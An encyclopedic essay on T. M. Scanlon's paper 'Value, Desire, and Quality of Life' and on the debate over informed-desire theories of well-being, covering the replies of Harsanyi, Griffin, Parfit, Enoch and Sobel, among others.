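# Scanlon's "Value, Desire, and Quality of Life" and informed-desire theories of value

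## Informed-desire theories and the question Scanlon's paper asked

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Desire theories, which have been popular since the middle of the twentieth century, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many defenders of this view count only the desires she would have if she had the relevant information and made no errors of reasoning. This version is called an informed-desire theory, while a version that counts people's desires just as they stand is called an actual-desire theory. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected both in a sixteen-page paper, *Value, Desire, and Quality of Life*.

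Scanlon gave the paper in Helsinki in 1988, at a conference on measuring the quality of life. It appeared in 1993 in *The Quality of Life*, a volume that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen edited for UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics. Other chapters deal with Swedish welfare research and with how an international agency should distribute health resources. "Quality of life" could mean several things in this setting, and Scanlon began by separating them. One can ask which circumstances are good to live in, what makes a life good for the person living it, or what makes a life valuable from the point of view of the universe. It also matters who is asking: the person deciding how to live, a parent or friend who wants to help her, an administrator with a duty to some group, or a voter choosing a policy. Scanlon allowed that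 desire theories suit economic and policy analysis, but he rejected them as an account of well-being for the individual and for use in moral argument.

Well-being in this sense is narrower than what is worth choosing all things considered. In *The Status of Well-Being*, a lecture that draws on the earlier paper, Scanlon (1996) describes someone who abandons a valued ambition to help his family. His new life may be the right one to choose, and it may even contain more joy and less stress than the old one would have. It can still be worse for him, because he gave up what he would have accomplished.

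### Parfit's three kinds of theory

Scanlon adopted a classification that the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His list of bad things includes being betrayed, being deceived and taking sadistic pleasure. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) reports that philosophers still tend to regard these three kinds of theory as the only plausible options.

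Desire theorists and objective list theorists could agree about every actual life, since people who knew all the facts might want exactly what is on the list. Parfit pointed out that their theories would still differ. Both can hold that being deceived is bad for a person, but the desire theorist holds that it is bad because the person does not want it, while the list theorist holds that the person does not want it because it is bad.

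Scanlon drew the boundary slightly differently, using "substantive good theory" for any view on which there are standards for judging a life that do not depend entirely on the desires of the person living it. Objective-list theories are the main case, but hedonism also counts, since hedonists deny that getting what you want improves your life unless it changes your experience.

### The case for desire

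The economist John Harsanyi gave one of the fullest defences of the view Scanlon was attacking, and replied to Scanlon, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, written at UNU-WIDER in 1992. He wrote of preferences rather than desires because a preference ranks one thing above another and a desire alone does not. He first argued against hedonism, saying that people want real success, love and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own pleasure in helping is secondary. A theory that considers only pleasant experience leaves these wants out, while a desire theory accepts them as they are.

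Harsanyi argued against objective standards by appealing to the person's own authority. Suppose Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history. According to Harsanyi, an observer may say that Peter has misjudged his talents or job prospects, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to be guided by that ranking. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by other people's value judgements. He also thought there were no rational grounds for defining someone's interests by a standard other than her own, and said he could hardly imagine what an argument for such a standard would look like. This second point is more a challenge than a proof, and Scanlon's paper is partly an attempt to meet it.

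The philosopher Peter Railton made a related suggestion in 1986, that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. In his 2016 handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood counts this as an interesting direct argument for the subjective approach, a kind of argument he does not expect to be common. The thought is that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that do not appeal to her and never will.

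The philosopher James Griffin, who defends an informed-desire theory in *Well-Being* (1986), complained that objective accounts seem to prescribe the same goods for everyone. Scanlon replied that any sensible list of goods allows for different needs, and that a list that includes pleasure also allows for different tastes. But he granted that Griffin was right to want more variation than this.

According to Harsanyi, nineteenth-century economists such as Jevons measured a person's good by the balance of pleasure over pain. From Pareto and Hicks onward, economists worked with preferences instead, because people reveal their preferences in their choices, while happiness is open only to introspection. In the modern approach, a utility function just represents a person's ranking of options in numbers, so that option x gets a higher number than option y if and only if the person prefers x to y.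 This definition doesn't imply that a higher number means a better life. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as Pigou treated desires as an indirect measure of states of mind, and later ones took the further step of holding that well-being consists in satisfying preferences.

Desire theories are also meant to explain what is good for people without first assuming that anything is good. Parfit called them "purely descriptive" because they appeal only to what a person prefers, or would prefer if she knew the facts, not counting facts about value. An informed-desire theory avoids assuming that anything is good only if it can describe the improvements it imagines in the person without making value judgements.

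### Why actual desires will not do

If every desire counts, too many facts about the world affect how well a person's life is going. A person can want a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, or want blue to have been Napoleon's favourite colour. Scanlon found it odd to suppose that her life goes better if these desires are satisfied, leaving aside any pleasure she takes in believing that they are. The case is different for an astronomer who has staked a career on a theory about the star. Parfit made the same point with an example in which I meet a stranger who has what doctors believe to be a fatal disease, strongly want him to recover, and never see him again. If he later recovers without my knowing, it is not plausible that my life has improved. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's own life, a version he named the Success Theory.

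People also want things because of false beliefs. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers medicine B because he believes that it is the best. B would do almost nothing against his type of pneumonia. If well-being were the satisfaction of actual preferences, giving him B would serve him better than giving him A. Harsanyi concluded that Ron's well-being depends on the preference he would have if he knew the medical facts, which is for A.

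Ron is mistaken only about the means to something he wants anyway, so an actual-desire theorist could try to handle his case by counting only what people want for its own sake. That reply does not work for a case Heathwood gives, in which I long for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that I have developed a severe allergy to cherries. I want the pie for itself, but it would still be a mistake to eat it. Griffin thought this kind of objection to actual desires "overwhelming", and Heathwood, who does not accept it, lists several other philosophers who regard it as decisive.

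The usual response, idealization, replaces the desires people have with those they would have after some imagined improvement. This works well for Ron and the pie but helps less with the star and the stranger, because a desire can be well informed and still have nothing to do with one's own life. Scanlon imagined admiring someone from afar and wanting her to succeed in her struggles. Knowing more about her character might strengthen the desire, but her fate would still make no difference to how well his own life goes. Harsanyi doubted that the theory needed a special rule here, because he thought a sensible person gives such remote desires very little weight. That may be true of the star, but it is less convincing for the admirer, who is sensible and cares a good deal about the woman's success.

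### How much "informed" has to demand

Before this debate began, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what that person would desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of their options. Three twentieth-century writers developed this idea in different ways.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test of whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Harsanyi describes it, a person pictures the likely consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied, as vividly as she can and repeatedly over some reasonable period. The desire is rational if it survives this process.

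Harsanyi's own definition has no such procedure. A person's informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi also required the preferences to be genuine. He excluded as "spurious" both compulsions, such as that of a neurotic who washes his hands an astonishing number of times a day, and preferences that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated.

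Scanlon quotes Griffin's description of informed desires as those "formed by an appreciation of the nature of [their] objects". Appreciating something can require more than knowing facts about it. A person who has never liked caviar might come to love it with a trained palate, and Griffin saw that this was awkward for his theory, since giving her caviar before she had trained her palate would not benefit her. Harsanyi thought the difficulty lay only in how the preference was described. On his view, the informed preference is for caviar eaten with a trained palate, and it implies nothing about caviar eaten without one.

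Harsanyi and Brandt disagree about drug addiction. An addict's craving might survive however often and vividly he confronts the facts, and by Brandt's test it would then be a rational desire, even if the addict himself had concluded that he would be much better off without the habit. Harsanyi asked why anyone should let "an arbitrary psychological procedure" settle the matter in place of his own rational judgement. If therapy fails to remove the craving, the addict can try medication or hypnosis. Harsanyi took Brandt to imply that an addict whose craving passes the test need not worry about it. The test doesn't imply that, because the addict's wish to quit might also survive, leaving him with two conflicting rational desires. But the test gives him no way to choose between them. Harsanyi's view does, because it counts whatever the addict decides after careful thought about the facts as his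 informed preference, whether he decides to quit or to carry on. The same rule applies to dying patients who want to stay on their painkillers, and to Freud, who refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly.

Parfit's example is an addict with no false beliefs. Suppose I inject you with a drug that will make you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and I guarantee your supply for life. A theory that adds up all your fulfilled desires implies that I have benefited you. Parfit responded by counting only "global" preferences, which are about your life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole, and you would globally prefer not to be an addict. Like Harsanyi, he gave the considered view authority over the urge, and neither of them based that authority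 on extra information.

In his commentary on the philosopher Dan Brock's chapter in the 1993 volume, Griffin gives a hard case of his own, a man who craves the limelight. The man knows the facts about himself and about the effects of his behaviour, and he still wants too much attention. More information would not change his desire, so a theory that requires only information has to count it. Harsanyi's exclusions may not cover it either, because the man is not obviously compulsive like the hand-washer, or deceived about what he wants. Griffin's formula can exclude the desire, provided that appreciating the nature of attention includes seeing how much of it is worth having, which we already judge when we say the man wants too much.

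The most famous case comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a talented man whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Parfit added that the man knows he could make great progress in some useful branch of applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. On the Success Theory, counting could be the better life for him. Harsanyi dismissed the case in a footnote, writing that the more pointless a piece of behaviour looks, the more plausible it is that a psychological disturbance lies behind it, and that this man "certainly" belongs with the disturbed. That diagnosis may well be right. Harsanyi used the pointlessness only as a sign of compulsion, so his theory stays formally free of value judgements. But if the grass-counter proved to be calm, healthy and under no compulsion, Harsanyi would have to accept that counting grass is best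 for him.

Parfit also imagined someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most prefer a life of causing as much pain as he can without being caught. One can reply that real people with full information would not want such things. Parfit thought this reply inadequate, because being right in actual cases does not save a theory that gives the wrong result in the imagined one. Sidgwick had already drawn that conclusion about his own formula, though Parfit remarks that those who quote it seldom notice. Sidgwick replaced it with the view that a person's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which assumes that there are good reasons to want some things and not others. Scanlon claimed that defenders of theories requiring only informed desires had made the same change without admitting it.

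## Scanlon's argument that desire does not make things good

Scanlon separated different questions about the quality of life because a desire theory can be a reasonable answer to one and a bad answer to another. In his 1996 lecture he also distinguished well-being from experiential quality, which is what a life would be like to live. Someone whose seemingly devoted friends are deceiving him has a worse life than someone with true friends, even if both are equally happy.

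Scanlon rejected the common assumption that one notion of well-being serves the individual planning her life, the friend who wants to help her, and anyone arguing about what is fair, and that the individual's use of it comes first. When a society makes a decision, there is a good case for taking its members' preferences as they stand, because the decision is theirs and second-guessing them would be paternalistic. But this is a reason about who should decide, and it doesn't support the idea that a person's preferences make things good for her. A society may also refuse to count preferences that come from hatred of other groups, which is a judgement about justice rather than about what would benefit the people who hold them. Scanlon thought that theories of social choice seem to support desire theories only when people confuse what a society should count in its decisions with what is good for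 a person.

Scanlon challenged the way desire theories explain why things are good for people. As the philosopher Wendell O'Brien puts it, on a desire theory what makes something good for a person "is simply the fact that she desires it". A critic can refute this by showing that something other than the desire explains why the thing is good, even without an example of someone wanting what is bad for her.

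### What an informed desire responds to

Scanlon's argument against informed-desire theories can be set out in four steps.

1. A desire is informed if the person has it because she understands what its object is like.
2. A desire of this kind is a response to features of the object that make it worth wanting.
3. Those features make the object good for her, and they would do so whether or not she came to desire it.
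4. So the desire does not make the object good. At most it is evidence that the object is good.

In the lecture, Scanlon uses the example of learning French. He supposes that if he fully appreciated how speaking French well would change his life, he would strongly want to master it. In that case he probably has a reason to learn French, and learning it would probably make his life better. But he doesn't have this desire now, so it can't be what gives him the reason or makes learning French good for him. His reason is the enjoyment and other benefits he would get from speaking it. The desire is only what he would feel if he were fully aware of those benefits.

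The conclusion depends on the difference between a ground of value, which makes a thing good, and evidence of value, which is a reason to believe that it is good. If a careful friend has read two novels and prefers one, her preference is evidence that it is the better book, but it is better because of its writing. Informed desires are good evidence in the same way, because someone who knows the facts about a thing is in a good position to judge it. Scanlon can therefore accept that the things we would want with full information are nearly always the things that are good for us, while denying that they are good because we would want them.

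The first premise fits Griffin's informed-desire theory, which requires an appreciation of the desired object, but not Brandt's, because a craving can pass Brandt's test even if the person sees nothing in the facts to recommend what she craves. The argument therefore does not apply to Brandt's theory, but he still has to answer Harsanyi's complaint that the test is arbitrary.

The second premise assumes a value judgement. New information can produce a desire without showing that anything is worth wanting, as when reading a menu makes someone hungry. A desire theorist can agree that informed desires are responses to features of their objects but deny that those features made the objects worth wanting before anyone desired them. Scanlon could reply that we trust informed desires over uninformed ones because we think the better-informed person has noticed something that matters. If information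 merely caused new desires, it would be hard to see why they should replace the old ones.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, that the features make the thing good whether or not anyone comes to want it. The French example makes this premise look easier to defend than it is, because speaking French is largely a means to enjoyment and other benefits. A desire theorist can say that speaking French is good because it leads to enjoyment, and that enjoyment is good because people want it. So the argument has to work for enjoyment and other things that people want for their own sake. In the lecture, Scanlon says that if someone asked why he listens to music, he could reply that he enjoys it. If the person then asked why enjoyment is a reason, it would be true but strange to add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life. It seems about as strange to add that he wants to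 enjoy himself. This gives the third premise some support, although the support is weaker where tastes differ, and defenders of desire theories emphasize such cases.

In the introduction to *The Quality of Life*, the volume in which Scanlon's chapter appeared, Nussbaum and Sen (1993) imagine that a country's authorities ask its women what they lack, and that the women express no unsatisfied desire for literacy. If we go by desires, they do not need literacy. Nussbaum and Sen object that people can hardly desire what they cannot imagine as a possibility. An informed-desire theorist can agree, and say that the women would want to read if they knew what reading would allow them to do. But Scanlon's point then applies, because the women would be learning what reading is good for, and a government that already knows this has a reason to build schools without first working out what the women would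 want.

Scanlon later treated goodness in the same way. On what he calls the buck-passing view, to say that something is good is just to say that it has properties that provide certain kinds of reasons, so its goodness is not an additional reason. Scanlon (2023) explains that he liked this view partly because these properties are less abstract than goodness, which makes it more obvious why they matter. His first examples were natural properties, but he later accepted that normative properties can provide reasons too, since the injustice of a practice can be a reason to try to change it.

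### Whether desires give us reasons

The argument about informed desires does not apply to the view that people's actual desires make things good. Scanlon had another argument that applies to both actual-desire and informed-desire theories. It uses the idea of a basic reason, which is a reason for acting that does not rest on another reason.

1. If something would make my life better, then whatever makes it do so gives me a reason to want it.
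2. On a desire theory, what makes my life better is getting what I desire.
3. So if a desire theory is true, my desires give me basic reasons.
4. Outside trivial cases, desires do not give basic reasons.
5. So desire theories are false.

The exception for trivial cases covers things like whims. If I feel like walking home by the river, and the street is just as quick and pleasant, feeling like it may be reason enough. In more serious cases, Scanlon thought that a person who desires something either expects to enjoy it or judges it worth having for some other reason. Her reason for pursuing it is then the enjoyment, or whatever makes it worth having.

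To test this, we need cases in which the desire changes while its object stays the same. Brandt gives the example of a child who wants to ride a roller-coaster when he is fifty. Suppose he turns fifty and no longer cares about roller-coasters. If desires gave basic reasons, his old wish should count for something, especially if he held it strongly and for years, but it seems to count for nothing. If he would enjoy the ride, he has a reason to go, but so does any other fifty-year-old who would enjoy it, even one who never had the wish.

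The obvious reply is that a desire counts only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. Scanlon says in the lecture that this restriction would be easy to understand if the benefit were the pleasure of knowing that one has got what one wanted, because a person can't get that pleasure from a desire he has lost. But desire theorists say that the benefit lies in the world's being as the person wants it to be, whatever he feels about it, and it is then less clear why present desires should have special authority. Requiring that the desire be informed doesn't help much either, because the boy could know everything about roller-coasters.

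Scanlon also considered desires that a person does not have yet, using the case of a nineteen-year-old who has no interest in old family photographs. He may still have a good reason to keep them, since he may well want them later. He will probably enjoy looking at them, and he may also come to see that they are worth keeping as a record of people who mattered to him. Either of these would explain why he should keep them, without appeal to the future desire itself. A future desire with neither of them behind it is much less persuasive as a reason. Parfit's addict, for example, knows that he will wake up every morning wanting another dose, but this gives him no reason to welcome his addiction.

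The same reasoning applies to a future parent. Someone who does not yet have children may not care about the quality of local schools, but she can expect to care a great deal once she is a parent. She has reason to consider this when she decides where to live. Her own future peace of mind may be part of that reason, but most of it is that her child will need a decent school. She will want the school because the child needs it, so her future desire does not add a separate reason.

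The first premise might seem to conflict with Scanlon's other views. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon (1998) claims that desires do not give us reasons and that well-being is less important in rational decision-making than people commonly suppose. If well-being has this limited role, it is not obvious why whatever improves my life must give me a reason. The lecture contains an answer, because Scanlon there calls well-being an "inclusive good", made up of things that are good in their own right. Friendship and enjoyment give me reasons directly, and I don't have to think of them as contributions to my well-being. He supports this by pointing out that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. If comfort mattered only as part of a lifetime total, giving it up would not be a sacrifice when the total went up.

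The claim that desires give no basic reasons is harder to establish. When I choose a film, I think about the film, not about my desire to see it, but it doesn't follow that seeing it would be good for me if I had no desire to. A desire theorist can accept everything Scanlon says about how choices look to the person making them and still hold that the film's features matter only because that person cares about them. The roller-coaster example is therefore better evidence for Scanlon than any description of how people deliberate, because it includes a desire that ought to count on the simplest desire theory but doesn't. The example doesn't refute a theory restricted to present desires, but defenders of that theory must explain why only present desires count.

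Scanlon accepted the economists' principle that a rational person maximizes expected utility, as long as they treated it as a claim about the structure of preferences. Suppose Anna prefers a new job to her present one, and her present job to unemployment. Let the new job have a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between keeping her present job and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the new job and a 30 per cent chance of unemployment, then her present job has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She should therefore give up her present job for a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the new job and a 20 per cent chance of unemployment, because its expected utility is 0.8. Her preferences about the jobs give her a reason to have certain preferences about the gambles. But the new job is better because of its pay, work and colleagues, not because she prefers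 it, and the theory starts from her judgement about those things. The theory also allows her to have preferences about other people's lives, so maximizing her utility need not mean doing what is best for her.

### The place of a person's aims

In the lecture, Scanlon did let people's actual attitudes partly determine what is good for them. Nobody can pursue everything worth pursuing, so living a life involves choosing among worthwhile aims. Once a person has such an aim, succeeding in it makes her life better, though the same result might have done nothing for her if she had chosen differently. The hypothetical desire to learn French made no comparable difference. Scanlon used "aim" broadly enough to include being a good son, which few people decide on at a particular moment. Because people have different aims, his view also allows for the variety that Griffin found lacking in objective accounts.

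An aim counts only if the person has no good reason to give it up, and the ease of achieving an aim is not normally a reason to adopt it. Without these conditions, anyone could improve her life by taking on as many easy aims as possible. Scanlon allowed an exception for a severely depressed person, who might benefit from even a trivial success.

Aims also differ in importance. On a seaside holiday, Scanlon might aim to show his child an unusual bird, or to swim every day. Neither aim is irrational, but achieving them hardly affects how well his life goes. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he gave more weight to comprehensive goals such as a career, a marriage or a political commitment. Someone who wants to be a successful physicist has reason to take the right courses and find the right instruments for an experiment, and these smaller successes matter mainly because they contribute to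 the larger one. Parfit used global preferences for a similar purpose, but Scanlon thought that aims explained more naturally why some successes matter more than others.

He then applied the idea to people who change their minds. Suppose a man spends years building a political movement and later joins a group that opposes it. A desire theorist has to decide whether his earlier or his later desire counts. Scanlon asked instead whether each cause is worthwhile, how much time and effort the man gave it, and how much he contributed. If he was right to abandon the movement as worthless, its success does him no good. If the movement was valuable and he was mistaken to leave it, Scanlon was inclined to say that its eventual success does make his life better. That last claim is open to doubt, since the man may regard the movement as the great mistake of his life.

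Well-being includes more than success in worthwhile aims. Pleasures can improve a life without anyone having aimed at them. Friendship depends on a person's aims but is more than success in one of them. A misanthrope may get help from devoted admirers, but he does not get the good of a special relationship with them, because he doesn't care about having one. Scanlon doubted that anyone would find a general theory of how much weight to give enjoyment, success and goods such as friendship. He thought that their weight depends on a person's particular goals and circumstances, and that people can decide how to live without such a theory.

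### A list for moral argument

Moral argument needs some common standard, because people who disagree about what they owe each other have to compare what each of them would lose. For this purpose, Scanlon's chapter proposes a substantive good theory, which makes claims about the things, conditions and opportunities that make life better. It lists the goods and bads that people have reason to accept as part of a common vocabulary, which they need to justify their actions and institutions to one another. The items on the list do not all follow from a single account of goodness.

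Hedonism offers a single account. In Harvard Magazine's *Accounting for a Good Life*, Scanlon describes it as a list with one item and finds it implausibly narrow. A longer list is more plausible but raises the question of why its items belong there. Scanlon (2011), in *A glimpse of Thomas M. Scanlon Jr.'s courses on issues in ethics*, writes that no poll can settle whether the quality of a life depends only on experience, only on desire, or on something else as well, because the correct answer depends on the merits of the arguments. Likewise, the list contains what people have reason to accept, which may differ from what they do accept. People can have different reasons for accepting the same item. One person may value health for the pleasures it allows and another for the work it makes possible, and both can agree that illness is a serious loss.

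A list designed for moral and political use can leave out much of what matters to individuals. Scanlon gives two examples. Rawls measured people's shares by income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect. Sen used the range of things a person is able to do and be, such as being in good health or taking part in social life. Scanlon points out that two people could be equal by either measure even if one is much happier and more successful. This is not a fault in the measures, because they cover only what basic social institutions are responsible for providing.

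Scanlon's list can also be quite coarse, since it need only pick out very severe losses. This removes much of the difficulty of ranking different ways of life. People who disagree about whether scholarship is better than sport can still agree that going blind is a grave loss, and use that agreement to decide whom to help first. But such a coarse list helps little when the losses are moderate and of different kinds, as they are in many ordinary policy disputes.

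Scanlon also set aside the question of what makes a life valuable, as opposed to good for the person living it. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in her commentary on the chapter, objected that the value of lives cannot be set aside. Scanlon's distinction is sound, since a person who sacrifices her own good for others may have a more valuable life that is worse for her. But the two judgements are harder to keep apart in practice. If a health authority uses quality-of-life scores to decide who should receive a scarce treatment, a low score for a disabled patient can easily turn into a judgement that her life is worth less than other people's. Limiting the list to severe losses would not prevent this, because such a list would probably include severe disability.

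## How defenders of desire theories reply

Harsanyi read Scanlon's paper in manuscript and replied to it in 1992. He agreed that, impulses aside, we want a thing because we assume it will be good for us to have it. But he asked how we know that it will be. In the case of friends, we know from our own and other people's experience that they give us company and emotional support, help us in practical ways and are fun to be with. Harsanyi saw all of these as ways of satisfying our needs, desires and interests. So he thought that even if we want friends because of what they are like, those qualities matter only because of other things we want.

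Harsanyi supported this with a thought experiment about solitary creatures who have no desire for social contact and cannot enjoy each other's company. They might find it useful to have others nearby who could help them, but friendship would have no intrinsic value for them. Similarly, science and philosophy would have no intrinsic value for creatures who lacked curiosity and disliked disciplined thought. Harsanyi concluded that friendship and knowledge are good for us because they are objects of basic desires, which human beings largely share because of their common nature and needs. Scanlon had admitted that his theory does not explain what makes the things on his list good. Harsanyi replied that the explanation was obvious and that Scanlon had arbitrarily excluded it.

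It is hard to deny that friendship would be worthless to Harsanyi's creatures. But they lack both the desire for company and the ability to enjoy it. To find out which matters, we can remove one at a time. Suppose first that they don't want company but would greatly enjoy it. Company then seems good for them, and an informed-desire theorist can agree, since the creatures would presumably want it if they knew what it was like. Now suppose that they constantly seek each other out but get no enjoyment, affection or help from it. It is much harder to believe that these meetings benefit them, and more information need not change their desire, because they may already know that they will get nothing from meeting. The thought experiment therefore shows that friendship is good only for creatures who can enjoy it or care about each other, not that desire makes it good.

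Harsanyi's method for working out what people would want supports this reading. If most knowledgeable people value something and one person has no interest in it, he assumed she would value it too if better informed. He made an exception for people who cannot take full advantage of the thing, such as someone who finds it very hard to keep friends. That exception depends on what a person can get from friendship rather than on whether she wants it.

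### Listing goods and explaining them

Scanlon's list doesn't explain why the things on it are good for people. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong actions, while the divine command theory explains what makes an action wrong. A desire theory explains why things are good for us without listing them. Fletcher thinks a list without an explanation is no worse off, because all explanation stops somewhere, and a desire theorist has little to add if someone asks why getting what we want is good for us. He grants that a deeper explanation is better, other things being equal, but he thinks the one desire theories offer counts too many things as good.

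Fletcher's own list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Each of these partly consists of a favourable attitude. Nobody can be a friend without affection, or achieve something without aiming at it. So Harsanyi's solitary creatures could not be friends, and they are not an example of friendship without value. The creatures with no curiosity are harder to deal with, because one can know something without caring about it. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list and suggests that where it seems good for someone, the real good may be an achievement or the exercise of a virtue. Parfit's list includes knowledge, so its defenders cannot give this answer.

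Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to supply the missing explanation. He argues that the goods on the list are all desirable, not merely desired. A desirable good meets five conditions. Most people want it most of the time, and most of those who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before. The satisfaction it gives is lasting. People who have overlooked its benefits can come to appreciate them, and people who lose it miss it badly. Many people, for example, barely notice their health until they fall ill. Revenge fails because its satisfaction does not last. Reichlin finds that friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet all five conditions.

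These conditions all concern what people want, enjoy or miss, so a desire theorist may suspect that this is really an informed-desire theory. Reichlin answers that people's desires are evidence that something is good but do not make it good, which is Scanlon's distinction between evidence and ground. But in that case the five conditions only help us decide what belongs on the list. To explain why it belongs there, Reichlin appeals to human nature, as Harsanyi did. Reichlin says that friendship is good for us because we are social animals. If a well-informed person tried friendship and remained indifferent to it, Reichlin would say that it was still a good for her, though perhaps a lesser one, and Harsanyi would deny it. Harsanyi's answer is more plausible. Scanlon could agree with him about this case, since Scanlon thought that friendship did nothing for a misanthrope who did not care about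 it.

Harsanyi also objected that a list of goods cannot rank different combinations of them. If two people have different assortments, he wrote, Scanlon's theory does not tell us which is more valuable, which a rational person should prefer, or how far her own attitudes may affect her preference. Fletcher and Reichlin also leave open how much weight each good should get. An informed-desire theory has the advantage of being able to rank assortments for a single person, since the better one is the one she would prefer if she were fully informed. Scanlon's shorter list of severe losses makes the ranking problem less pressing but does not solve it.

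The advantage is smaller when we compare two people, which is what Harsanyi was discussing. He proposed that we imagine being in each person's circumstances with that person's attitudes, and ask which combination we would prefer, setting aside our own attitudes as far as we can. But someone who set aside all her attitudes would have nothing to base a preference on, and if she keeps some, the result depends on which she keeps. Harsanyi thought we could set our attitudes aside well enough, as a historian with strong political views can still write fairly about the past. In the same discussion he remarked that Socrates's scholarly values are presumably far superior, intrinsically, to those of a pleasure-seeking fool. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that an observer may not criticize Peter for choosing history on the ground that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable.

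### Griffin's formal reading

Griffin accepted more of Scanlon's argument than Harsanyi did. In *Well-Being* he agreed that an informed person wants things because of their features. He used the satisfaction of desire to give a formal account of what it is for something to be good for a person, which is that she would want it if she appreciated its nature. He did not count that satisfaction as a further good alongside enjoyment, accomplishment and deep personal relationships. Someone who learns French, for example, gets the pleasure of speaking it and the accomplishment of having mastered it, but no third benefit from satisfying her informed desire.

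This brings Griffin so close to Scanlon that Harsanyi, in a single essay, called Griffin's views quite close to his own in one note and somewhat similar to Scanlon's in another. In the second note, he complained that Griffin made value depend on "nonnatural qualities" without telling us how to recognize them.

Griffin and Scanlon's remaining disagreement depends on what it takes to appreciate something. The example of the man who craves the limelight showed that Griffin's account is defensible only if appreciating a thing includes seeing how much it is worth. But then the account would be like defining a good argument as one that a perfect judge of arguments would accept. That definition may be true, but we can't use it until we know what makes an argument good.

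Griffin could reply that neither value nor desire comes first, and that we cannot understand how a feature makes a life better without understanding why an informed person would be drawn to it. This is reasonable, but it is no longer the view that desire makes things good. Griffin also wanted a way to measure well-being, and an informed person's ranking of different lives would provide one, but Scanlon could use the same ranking as evidence of well-being.

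### Why desires need correcting

David Enoch developed a related objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If desires make things good, the natural theory counts the desires people actually have, but that theory gives the wrong answers in many cases. An informed-desire theory gives better answers, but Enoch argued that its defenders have no good reason of their own for correcting people's desires. We replace a watch's batteries so that it will show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in making it more accurate. Similarly, Enoch thought, improving desires makes sense only if we are using them to detect what is already good.

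Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, grants that there is something for an informed desire to get right, but replies that it is what the option is like, not how good it is. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and in a sense does not want the one she would actually have. Information matters because it lets her react to the option itself.

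Sobel compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the person's palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester can take them without any idea which flavour she prefers or ought to prefer. Sobel also doubts that informed-desire theorists are rigging the results. It is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want, and anyone trying to guarantee certain answers would have chosen a more predictable method.

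This reply also helps with Scanlon's argument, because it explains why informed desires should replace uninformed ones without assuming that the informed person has noticed something worth wanting. But it does not explain why her reaction should make the thing good for her. The desire about the distant star, for instance, could be fully informed, and yet fulfilling it might not benefit the person who has it. Sobel set out only to show that desire theorists have their own reason for idealizing, and he seems to be right about that.

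A referee suggested to Sobel another reading of the ice-cream test, on which the person may already have wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and tasting just tells her which one that is. Sobel answered that Enoch could not make this objection, because Enoch thought that even using information about means needed a special justification. But Scanlon can make it, since he thinks enjoyment is what gives her a reason to choose one flavour over another.

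The test is also simpler than most choices, because tasting each flavour tells her nearly everything she needs to know. Nobody can sample whole lives this way. Sobel had pointed out that a person who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience one the way someone who has never kissed anybody would. He accepts that if idealization cannot give people an accurate impression of their options, it loses this justification.

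### Theories that count desires as they are

Other philosophers avoid Enoch's objection by refusing to correct desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that satisfying a desire can benefit a person just as much when the desire comes from a false belief. Heathwood applies a similar view to the cherry pie. Eating the pie is good in itself for me because I badly want it, but bad for me on the whole because it will make me ill and frustrate many of my later desires, such as the desire to go for a hike. We can reach this verdict without guessing what I would want if I knew about my allergy.

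Heathwood also avoids the problem of giving caviar to someone who does not yet like it. Harsanyi dealt with this by redescribing her preference, while Railton asked what her informed self would want for her as she actually is. But Heathwood points out that her informed self might despise her for her ignorance and wish her ill. We could require that her informed self care only about her well-being, but then the theory would use the idea of well-being to explain well-being.

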